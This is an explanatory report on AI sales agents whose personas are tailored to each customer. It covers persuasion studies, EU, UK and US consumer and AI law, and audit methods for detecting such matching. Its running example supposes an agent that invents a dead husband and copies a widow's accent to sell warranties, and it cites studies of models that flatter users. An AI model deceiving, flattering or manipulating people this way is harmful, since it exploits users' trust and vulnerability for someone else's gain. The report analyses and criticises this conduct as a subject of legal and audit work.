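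Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried to help people recognise tailored advertising on their own. They showed women beauty advertisements written for extroverts or introverts and asked which ones targeted their own personality. Women who had first answered a short questionnaire about extroversion and seen their score were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had done the same for an unrelated trait. In a second experiment, the questionnaire helped even without a score, but reading a description of extroversion did not.

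People can recognise an attempt at persuasion without resisting it, and the researchers measured only recognition. Carrella's pop-ups showed people which advertisements were tailored, but people still found those advertisements more persuasive. The training would also be hard to adapt to personas, because the customer can know her own accent without knowing why the agent shares it.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to persuasion by AI. In its tutorial, LLMimic, people play the role of a language model in training by predicting words and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. In a trial with 274 Americans, some took the tutorial and others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended hotels.

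The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of people would agree without the tutorial, about 37% would agree after it. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The agents adapted their replies to people's demographic details, but the trial had no untailored version for comparison, so it can't show whether the tutorial protects against tailoring in particular. The tutorial group was also less likely to give to charity, which suggests that some of the protection was general reluctance.

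### Saying "this AI was made to resemble you"

Telling a customer "this is an AI" corrects a different mistake than telling her "this AI was made to resemble you." She learns from the first disclosure that she isn't talking to a real widow. She could infer that the accent doesn't reflect a real background, but she might still assume that every customer hears the same voice. She learns from the second disclosure that the shop chose the resemblance because of who she is. Existing legal duties to disclose that a chatbot is an AI mostly address the first mistake.

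As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether the second notice reduces the attitude change caused by a matched persona, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Carrella's results with pop-ups suggest the notice would do little, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest it could help if it revealed why the persona resembles the user. Participants in Bailenson's follow-up reacted badly when they learned that a candidate's picture contained their own face, but matching someone's accent is much less intimate than using their face without consent.

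Giving users a choice might work better than a notice. Wei and colleagues recommend letting people inspect adaptation based on their bodies and switch to a mode with no sensing. A shop could let the customer pick the agent's voice, which would make it clear that the accent is a setting and let her decide whether the agent sounds like her. The shop doesn't need to offer a choice about the dead husband, because it can leave him out.

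## What does consumer law say about a persona built for one customer?

No statute in the EU, the UK or the US appears to mention personas matched to the user. Sellers who use them are subject to general rules against misleading or pressuring customers, and to newer rules on AI and personal data. As of December 2026, those rules probably make it unlawful in all three places for the sales agent to claim it has a dead husband. They restrict its accent and apparent age much less.

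### Misleading the customer

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which remains in force. It covers whatever a trader does to sell to consumers, so a shop is as responsible for its chatbot's sales talk as for a salesperson's.

A misleading action gives consumers false information or is otherwise likely to deceive them. The deception must concern one of seven matters listed in the Directive, including the price, the product's main characteristics and the need for a repair. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made.

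The claim about a dead husband is plainly false, but it is less clear which of the seven matters it falls under. It best fits the "attributes" of the trader or its agent. The shop could argue that marital status isn't one of these, because the Directive's examples are mostly commercial, such as assets and qualifications. A regulator could reply that the seven matters also cover the motives for a commercial practice. The agent presents its recommendation as advice from a woman who has been through the same loss, but it recommends warranties because the shop profits from them.

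The shop might also deny that the story affects anyone's purchase. That would be hard to believe if the shop had written the story, since it would have had little other reason to include it. If the model made up the husband unprompted, as the bots on Reddit made up their identities, the shop could say it didn't intend to deceive anyone. This wouldn't help much, because the Directive doesn't require intent.

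The case would be much easier if the agent said "I bought this cover myself after my husband died". Falsely presenting oneself as a consumer is on the Directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that the claim influenced anyone.

The accent is harder to challenge. A trader can mislead through overall presentation even when every statement is true, so a regulator could argue that the accent falsely suggests a shared background. But the regulator would have to show that customers infer this from the accent and that the inference concerns one of the seven matters.

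The Directive also bans leaving out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The shop did not tell the customer why the agent sounds like her. However, she can compare the warranty's price and terms without knowing this, so a court might not consider the omitted information material.

### Exploiting her grief

A second group of rules covers aggressive practices, in which a trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to pressure her in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

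When authorities decide whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement could easily qualify. The shop only inferred that the customer had been widowed, but it would struggle to argue that it didn't know, because it was confident enough in the inference to build a persona on it.

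Whether the agent applied any pressure is less clear. In a 2019 case about the telephone company Orange Polska, the EU's Court of Justice held that it was not aggressive in itself for couriers to wait while customers read and signed contracts. But a courier who made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking might be acting aggressively. Under that ruling, an agent that mentions its own loss once and then describes the warranty is probably acting lawfully, but one that brings up the customer's husband each time she declines may not be.

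A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive still breaches the Directive's general clause if the trader falls short of professional diligence and the practice is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the care and honesty that consumers can reasonably expect. A practice materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to decide differently.

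A case about the accent has its best chance under this clause, because the clause doesn't require a false statement. A regulator could argue that an honest trader doesn't use a customer's data to decide where its agent should appear to come from. The shop would point out that companies have long hired local people for their call centres. Even if the regulator won that argument, it would still have to show that the accent impairs the customer's ability to make an informed decision.

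### Whose reaction counts

Courts usually judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Such a person might like a persona's familiar accent but still read the warranty terms. But in *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about a lender that offered insurance alongside its loans, the Court of Justice held that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A tendency to trust people who sound familiar could be one such bias.

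If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, a court judges it by the average member of that group. For an agent built for older Spanish speakers, the court would consider how an average older Spanish speaker would react. The Directive has a further rule for groups who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, when the trader could reasonably foresee that the practice would affect them. Grief is not on that list, and being in her sixties would be weak grounds for calling a woman credulous or infirm.

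In its 2021 guidance on the Directive, the European Commission treats the Directive's list of vulnerabilities as non-exhaustive, because vulnerability can also depend on a person's situation. It also accepts that authorities can judge a highly personalised practice from the point of view of the single person who received it. A court taking that approach could consider how the story affected a Spanish-speaking woman who had just lost her husband, and the shop could not defend itself by saying that most customers would have found the story odd. The guidance doesn't bind courts, though, and no well-known judgment applies this single-person standard to a persona.

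### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets all of several conditions. The table applies them to a single sale of an ordinary warranty.

| Condition | Invented husband | Matched accent |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, deceptive | Arguable |
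| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Probably, if the story sells warranties | Hard to show |
| The person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | Possible | Possible, for a few customers |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The words "aim or effect" mean that a company can break the rule without intending the result. In its 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone planning them. This matters for a shop whose software tries accents at random and keeps the ones that lead to sales.

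The requirement of significant harm is the biggest obstacle. The Act's preamble describes this as a sufficiently important adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests. An overpriced warranty for a washing machine is unlikely to reach that level. The guidelines let authorities consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. If, for example, 50,000 customers each wasted €100, they would lose €5 million in total. A regulator could argue that this is significant harm, since the Act covers groups as well as individuals, but the outcome would be uncertain. The case would be much stronger against a romance scammer or a companion app that persuaded a widow to risk her savings.

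The preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not harmful manipulation in themselves. A shop would rely on this to defend the persona's accent, but it would be a poor defence of the lie about the husband, because a lie that breaks consumer law is not a legitimate practice.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative or deceptive technique. Material distortion and significant harm are again conditions. Under the guidelines, a specific social or economic situation includes temporary hardships such as unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness, because anyone can experience it. A widow's grief would probably be left out for the same reason, although a system that exploits it could still come under Article 5(1)(a).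 The customer's age might count if the agent took advantage of difficulties that come with it, such as trouble following complicated terms, but not if the agent merely sounded her age.

Fines for breaking either prohibition can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that lawmakers did not design Article 5(1) with people's relationships with conversational AI in mind. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to make users emotionally dependent. That rule would apply to systems that minors can use, so it wouldn't obviously help a widow in her sixties.

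### Telling her that it is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must be told clearly, no later than their first interaction. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that penalties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems are on hold, but the duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026.

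That delay comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act in June 2026. They give extra time to comply with the part of Article 50 that requires generators of synthetic text, sound and images to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The Commission first proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, but lawmakers brought the deadline forward to 2 December 2026. The duty to identify a chatbot, which is in a different part of Article 50, did not change.

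The sales agent must therefore tell the customer that it is software, but Article 50 doesn't require it to explain why it has her accent. The disclosure could even help the shop, which can then argue that no reasonable customer would believe the husband is real. A regulator would reply that a notice at the top of the chat doesn't cancel the effect of a detailed personal story further down, and could point to experiments in which AI labels barely reduced persuasion.

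Companies that use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. An invented woman's face may fall outside that definition because she doesn't exist. A face blended with the customer's own, or a clone of the customer's voice, is more likely to meet it.

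Some restrictions depend on how the shop learns about the customer. If its software analysed her voice or face to place her in an age group, the shop would probably have to tell her. The Act bans any system that infers an individual's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. A shop therefore can't infer her race from her face and pick an avatar to match, even if the avatar is harmless. The shop in the running example didn't analyse her face or voice, so neither rule applies.

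### Limits on profiling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also regulates the information behind a persona, but not the persona itself. The shop needs a lawful basis for using the customer's data and must tell her why it uses the data. Recording that she reads Spanish so that it can answer her in Spanish should be easy to justify. Guessing that she has been widowed, and using that guess to sell her something, is harder to justify, because a shop that relies on its own commercial interest as its lawful basis must weigh that interest against hers, including what she would reasonably expect.

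Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. A shop would normally need explicit consent to use them for marketing. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could deduce from ordinary data. Choosing a face to match the customer's inferred ethnicity would therefore be legally risky. Her widowhood is the most exploitable fact about her, but it has less protection because it is not a special category.

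She also has a right to object to profiling for direct marketing, and the shop must stop if she does. But she would first need to suspect that the shop was profiling her. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists the GDPR among the laws that the package would amend, so these rules may change.

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special categories of data, and from showing minors advertisements based on any profiling. It doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own goods, but it does cover a marketplace where other traders sell theirs. The Act also prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, except where the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers the practice.

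Since October 2025, an EU regulation on political advertising has allowed advertisers to target people online with their personal data only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. It bans all profiling that uses special categories of personal data. If the agent were promoting a party instead of a warranty, its operator couldn't lawfully use a change to her account to decide that she should hear from a fellow widow. The regulation would apply only if the conversation counted as political advertising, which generally requires payment or an organised campaign.

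### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force. They are therefore unlikely to apply before 2028.

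The proposal would help the widow most by changing the definition of vulnerability so that the vulnerable-group rule covers people affected by "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". This wording comes from the current rules on aggressive practices, where it helps only if the trader has also applied pressure. In the vulnerable-group rule, it could support a case against a gentle, friendly agent.

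Commentators disagree about how much this would help. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which they say consolidates existing interpretations. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". In her view, exhaustion, money worries, loneliness and distress all change how people respond to commercial pressure. Many people in those states would struggle to prove that their judgement was impaired. A recent widow has a better chance than most, but a woman who is only lonely might fail the test even though the same agent would work on her.

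Article 10 of the proposal would ban every trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This would fill the gap left by the Digital Services Act, which covers only platforms. Article 10 is also more likely than the proposal's other provisions to cover a matched accent or face, because it doesn't require a false statement about a listed matter. Courts would have to decide whether an agent's voice is part of the interface, and whether choosing it to suit one customer is manipulation.

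The proposal would also add ten manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, to the blacklist. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, lists some of them, such as creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Others include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. These all concern what an interface shows or how hard it is to refuse, not who the seller appears to be. However, the Commission could add new patterns without a full legislative procedure, so it could in principle blacklist covert matching later.

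The articles on personalisation would have little effect on the sales agent. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling that uses special categories of data, or that targets people the trader knows to be minors. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the blog did not find that ban in Article 12. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, have children or think of themselves as losers.

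Article 13 would protect vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that they are vulnerable. The shop couldn't use the customer's grief as a reason to raise the price of the warranty, but it could still have an agent of her age and accent sell it to her at the usual price, unless Article 10 or the general rules prevented that.

The provisions about AI agents don't fill this gap either. Dolejš explains that they concern software that buys things on a consumer's behalf, and are meant to stop it from becoming a "double agent". The washing machine agent works only for the shop, so they don't cover it. Article 17 recognises that some AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but according to Domínguez de Olazábal it would mostly require companies to provide an off switch.

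The proposal's biggest practical effect might be on enforcement. The Commission could pursue widespread cross-border infringements itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A company that uses the same matching software in many countries would then face one investigator who could examine its use in all of them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the British version of the Directive in April 2025. It kept the same basic structure but would protect the widow better in two ways. False information can concern anything relevant to a consumer's decision, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that the husband falls under a listed topic. The Act also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of "the circumstances they are in", as well as their age, health or credulity, and recent bereavement is a natural example. The Competition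 and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law, without going to court first. The accent would still be difficult to challenge, because the regulator would have to show that it misled the customer, put undue pressure on her or materially distorted her decision.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

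The agent's claim about a husband is a false statement of fact, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The shop's best defence is that no reasonable person would believe a machine had a husband. But the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. Its policy statement gives the example of a cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims. By the same reasoning, the FTC could judge the agent's story from the viewpoint of a recently bereaved woman.

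The FTC has acted against invented people before, in a 2014 case against JDI Dating, which ran dating sites. New users received messages that appeared to come from interested members nearby, but they had to pay to reply, and nearly all the messages came from computer-generated profiles. The company agreed to stop and to pay $616,165. It had matched its fictional members to the user at least by location. The deception was the claim that those members existed and were interested, so the case supports an action over the widow's husband much more strongly than one over an accent.

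A practice can also be unfair without deceiving anyone. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the injury must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional effects ordinarily won't make a practice unfair, and the customer can avoid a loss on the warranty by declining it. The FTC could argue that she can't reasonably avoid an influence she doesn't know about. Its argument would be stronger if it could show how many more warranties customers buy because of the accent.

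A more specific FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including testimonials that misrepresent whether the person exists or has used the product. "I lost my husband too" is probably not a testimonial, because it doesn't describe experience with the warranty. "This warranty saved me when my machine broke" would be a testimonial from a woman who doesn't exist. Companies that knowingly break the rule risk civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which the FTC generally can't obtain for a first breach of section 5 alone.

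Some states have added disclosure laws, which the table compares.

| Law | In force since | What it requires | Does it cover the sales agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | No deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity, and through it about the content of a message, to make a sale or influence a vote | Yes, unless it discloses that it is a bot |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | A notice that the companion is an AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Probably not, because bots used only for customer service are exempt |
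| New York's synthetic performer law | June 2026 | A conspicuous notice when an advertisement includes a synthetic human performer | Perhaps, if it has a realistic face and the chat counts as an advertisement |

A shop can satisfy all three by saying that the agent or performer is artificial. None requires it to say that it chose the persona for this customer. New York's law also exempts audio advertisements, so it doesn't cover an agent with a matched voice but no face. California's companion chatbot law would matter more if the fictional widow were a friend in an app who later recommended insurance. It lets users injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

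In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how the companies develop and approve characters, earn money from users' engagement and use personal information. The answers could show whether any of them tailors characters to individual users.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and nothing public suggests that the FTC is investigating matched personas.

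### Resemblance that makes no claim

A shop that took careful legal advice would remove the persona's claim to have a husband but keep its accent. A regulator can quote the claim and show that it is false. An accent or a face includes no statement to disprove, so a regulator first has to establish what customers take it to mean. Current law may therefore push sellers away from claimed life stories and towards kinds of matching that are harder to challenge.

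The law is also hard to apply when a persona has only a small effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a better persona raises the share of customers who buy a warranty from 10% to 10.5%. Among a million customers, that is 5,000 extra sales, worth $200,000 to a shop that makes $40 on each. Yet 199 in every 200 customers would have made the same decision anyway, so it is hard to say that the accent changed the average consumer's decision. According to the Directive's preamble, the average consumer test is not a statistical one, so judges are free to find against the shop or to dismiss an effect that shows up only in statistics.

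Some people think the existing general clauses are enough. The Commission's review of consumer law found that the law's principle-based rules had given businesses the certainty they needed, although it also found gaps. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, describes a Brussels roundtable where experts said current EU laws already protect vulnerable consumers robustly. Many participants also thought a situational definition of vulnerability could harm privacy, because companies would have to collect more information to find out who was vulnerable.

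The privacy objection is weak for a tailored persona. The shop has already inferred that the customer is a widow, and it could obey a rule against exploiting that inference by not making it. The proposed Digital Fairness Act also states that its limits on personalised advertising and prices don't oblige traders to process more data to identify vulnerable consumers.

A better argument for the general clauses is that regulators can apply them as the evidence warrants. Much of the research suggests that matched accents hardly affect what people buy, and if so, a specific ban would burden sellers for little benefit. If a study shows a large effect, it would help a regulator prove material distortion under the current law. A specific ban would also be hard to write, because every voice has an accent and some customers ask for a familiar one.

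Supporters of new rules reply that general clauses are slow and expensive to enforce. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC considers current EU law insufficient for unfair digital practices. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design, but points out that such designs have spread anyway. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement and to companies' advantage in power and information. That advantage is especially large with matched personas, because the shop can measure how each accent affects its sales, while a regulator relying on the general clause would have to reconstruct the effect from outside.

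Lawmakers could require businesses to disclose matching without deciding whether it is manipulative, as they have done with personalised prices. EU traders must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York requires many businesses to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A similar rule for personas would need exceptions for language and for voices that customers choose themselves. Under such a rule, the shop would have to tell the widow that it had picked her agent's accent for her, which no current law clearly requires.

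## How could an outsider detect that a persona is being matched to users?

Tailoring is a difference between conversations with different users, so a customer buying a washing machine can't tell from her own conversation whether the shop chose the agent's accent for her, uses it with every customer or assigns accents at random.

To detect matching, an outsider needs to compare many conversations with customers who differ in a known way. Asking the agent doesn't help. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models are unreliable at explaining their own output, and the agent may have no information about how the shop chose its voice. Comparing notes with a neighbour is a little better, but a model can respond differently to identical messages, so two conversations may differ for reasons unrelated to the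 customers.

### Setting up a paired-profile audit

In a paired-profile audit, auditors present a system with users who differ in only one trait and compare how it behaves. They first choose the trait and how the system will learn about it. For example, a user can state her ethnicity or write in a dialect associated with it, and the system might react to only one of these signals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tests the two signals separately, using over 24,000 responses from two language models to Black, Singaporean and white user profiles.

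Suppose auditors want to know whether the sales agent treats bereaved customers differently. They invent two customers, both women in their sixties who grew up in Seville and now live abroad. Both follow the same script, in which they mention Seville while asking about machines. The only difference is that one customer's account record recently changed from a couple's names to a single name. The auditors keep the bereavement out of the chat because mentioning a late husband would invite personal replies whatever the shop intended.

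Before the first session, the auditors list the features they will record, such as the agent's accent, apparent age, claimed origin and claimed family. They run many sessions with each profile, using a new account each time so that the agent can't remember an earlier visit. They run the two profiles' sessions in random order over the same days. Otherwise, a change caused by a software update halfway through could be mistaken for a response to the customer.

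People who don't know which customer profile was used then code the agent's statements. They should see the statements one at a time, since a single reply about widowhood could reveal the profile and affect how they code the rest.

Coders should also record what the agent claims rather than whether the claim matches the customer. An agent that tells everyone it comes from Seville would seem to match a customer from Seville but not one from Oslo, even though it adapted to neither. Here both customers come from Seville, so the problem doesn't arise. When the profiles have different backgrounds, the auditors must compare how often the agent makes a given claim to each.

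Searching transcripts for keywords takes less work than reading them, but it can miss obvious adaptation. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Meta's Llama model replied partly or entirely in Spanish when users said they were Hispanic, and the researchers' keyword search missed this. An AI grader can judge meaning, if auditors check it against human coders. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, the researchers' AI grader agreed with the majority of human coders on 275 of 299 responses.

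### A worked example

Suppose the agent claims to also come from Seville in 68 of 200 sessions (34%) with the bereaved profile and 36 of 200 (18%) with the other, a difference of 16 percentage points. These figures are all invented.

The standard error estimates how much that difference would vary by chance if the auditors repeated the audit. It is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or about 4.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 7.5 to 24.5 points. This range excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the auditors tested only this feature.

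If outsiders tested 20 features, they would need a stricter significance threshold. Even if the agent adapted none of them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one differed significantly at the usual 5% level, assuming the features vary independently. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, giving 0.25%. The Seville result, with a p-value of about 0.03%, would still be significant.

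The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. Two hundred sessions from ten accounts would provide less information, because the agent may treat the same account similarly each time. Small differences also require a much larger audit. The auditors would need about 6,000 sessions with each profile to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 20%.

The 16-point difference would show that the system adapts its claims to the account record, but not that anyone at the shop intended this. The model might tend to seek common ground with users who seem bereaved, or the software might have automatically kept whichever claims sold warranties.

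A test with fictional customers would not show that the claim persuades anyone. Measuring an effect requires a randomised trial of what real customers buy.

### Precedents in advertising

The closest precedents for such an audit come from advertising. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and the platform's software decides which members of it see the advertisement. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues spent over $2,800 on advertisements to test whether this decision depends on who is in the picture (*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, 2022). The advertisements in each set differed only in the picture and ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience.

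Facebook reported the location of each advertisement's viewers but not their race. The researchers used voter records to target white people in Florida and Black people in North Carolina, so that each viewer's state indicated their race. They also ran a second copy of each advertisement with the states reversed, to cancel out other differences between the two states.

Photographs of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for photographs of white people. Photographs can also differ in clothing, lighting or expression, so a second test used computer-generated faces that kept these constant. The gap remained, with an audience that was 81% Black for pictures of Black adults and 50% Black for pictures of white adults.

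Facebook's software sometimes showed pictures of people to viewers who did not resemble them. It showed photographs of teenage girls mostly to men, and pictures of younger women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over. The software favours the viewers it predicts will respond, and resemblance only sometimes predicts this. A sales agent that learns from purchases could behave the same way, so an auditor who looked only for resemblance might miss a flirtatious young persona that the system reserves for older men.

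Delivery could also depend on viewers' reactions, if people click on faces like their own and the software learns from the clicks. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) tested this with images so transparent that people could barely see them, though software could still read them. Advertisements with masculine images reached audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for feminine ones. Viewers are unlikely to have reacted to images they could barely see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images itself.

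These advertising audits test which people are shown a given face, whereas persona tailoring changes the face shown to each person. Paired comparison works the same way in both cases, but advertising auditors have an advantage because Facebook gives advertisers statistics on who saw each advertisement. A shop has no reason to publish which accents its agent uses with each type of customer.

### When average effects hide differences

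AI agents can now play the fictional users. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days around the 2024 American election. They created 14 fictional users with different politics and backgrounds and gave each one 80 accounts. A language model decided what each account liked or followed, using the same instructions for all 80 accounts of a given user. Of those 80, 20 kept the original profile and three groups of 20 signalled a different age, gender or location to the platform.

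Keeping the agents' instructions the same avoids a problem with studying real users, whose behaviour varies with their age or gender. An older woman may see different posts because X knows her age or because she has liked different things. With the agents, a difference between groups of accounts must start with the profile.

On average, the profile changes made little difference to the posts that X's algorithm promoted. The researchers tested 18 average effects. Two were statistically significant, but neither remained so after correction for multiple tests. Yet broader tests rejected the hypothesis that the changes had no effect on any of the fictional users. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change could increase one kind of content for one fictional user and reduce it for another, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

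A sales agent might claim a shared background more often with bereaved older women and less often with bereaved young men. An audit that pooled the two groups could find nothing, because the differences could cancel out. Auditors should name the important subgroups in advance and run enough sessions with each. If they instead search through subgroups until one shows a difference, they will eventually find one by chance. Morosini and colleagues had only 20 accounts per group and treat their results for individual users as exploratory.

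### Tests of language models

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether language models change their answers with the user's identity. They added the same questions to the end of 8,011 conversations between real people and chatbots. The questions had answers that shouldn't depend on who was asking, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave detectably different answers to Black and white users, and to women and men, on more than half the questions in some subject areas.

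With thousands of conversations per question, even a slight change in the probability of a "yes" can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salaries was just over $400. About 5% of questions would also show a significant difference by chance in any comparison between two groups. The conversations differed in topic as well as in the users' identities, so the models may have reacted partly to the topic.

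Both models gave older users more politically conservative answers to factual questions, which might look like opinion matching. They also gave Black users more conservative answers than white users, which a model imitating American voting patterns would not do. However, most of the Black participants were from Africa, so American politics may be the wrong comparison.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide clearer evidence that models adapt their opinions. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user when it should have objected or added a qualification. Before each message, they placed a one-paragraph description of that user, a description of somebody else, or nothing. The matching description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average across 14 models, while the other description made little difference. The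 increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The wrong description is a useful control because it tests whether adding any personal details would have caused the same rise. A sales audit could copy it. The researchers also found that the right description added only 3.9 points when a long, unrelated discussion of science and mathematics separated it from the message. An auditor who puts a profile directly before a question may therefore find more adaptation than a user would see late in a long chat.

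Neither experiment examined who the model claimed to be. As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have tested whether a commercial assistant or sales agent changes its claimed identity, face or voice to match the user.

### What a company's records can show

Inspectors with access to the shop's own records could check for matching more directly. They could look for a rule linking what the system recorded about each customer to the persona settings it used. If the shop has compared personas against each other, its records may also show how many warranties each one sold, which no outside audit can measure.

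Inspectors need the chat transcripts as well as the settings, because a model may invent a personal detail mid-chat, such as a dead husband, that the settings won't show. Even when a regulator has the power to demand these records, inspectors depend on the company to hand over complete and accurate ones.

Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements illustrates that dependence. In 2022, Meta agreed to narrow the differences in gender and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it. Meta pays an outside reviewer to check its compliance. But Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the reviewer recalculates these differences from totals that Meta supplies and has little means of checking those totals.

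The researchers, who had no inside access, bought pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The official reviewer could not have found this, because Meta gives it no information on costs. According to the Justice Department, court oversight of the system was due to end on June 27, 2026.

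### Reading the model's estimate of the user

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to read what it has inferred about a user by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations featuring users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They fed these to an open version of Llama 2 and trained probes on its internal numbers. The probes identified the user's trait 94% to 98% of the time in conversations they had not seen.

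The probes' accuracy may come from the wording of the conversations rather than from a picture the model forms of its user. For *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the text of the same conversations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The models that wrote the conversations had instructions to make each trait show, so any method that picks up on wording would do well. As Garg acknowledges, Llama 2 may still form a picture of its user, but the probes' accuracy can't establish that it does.

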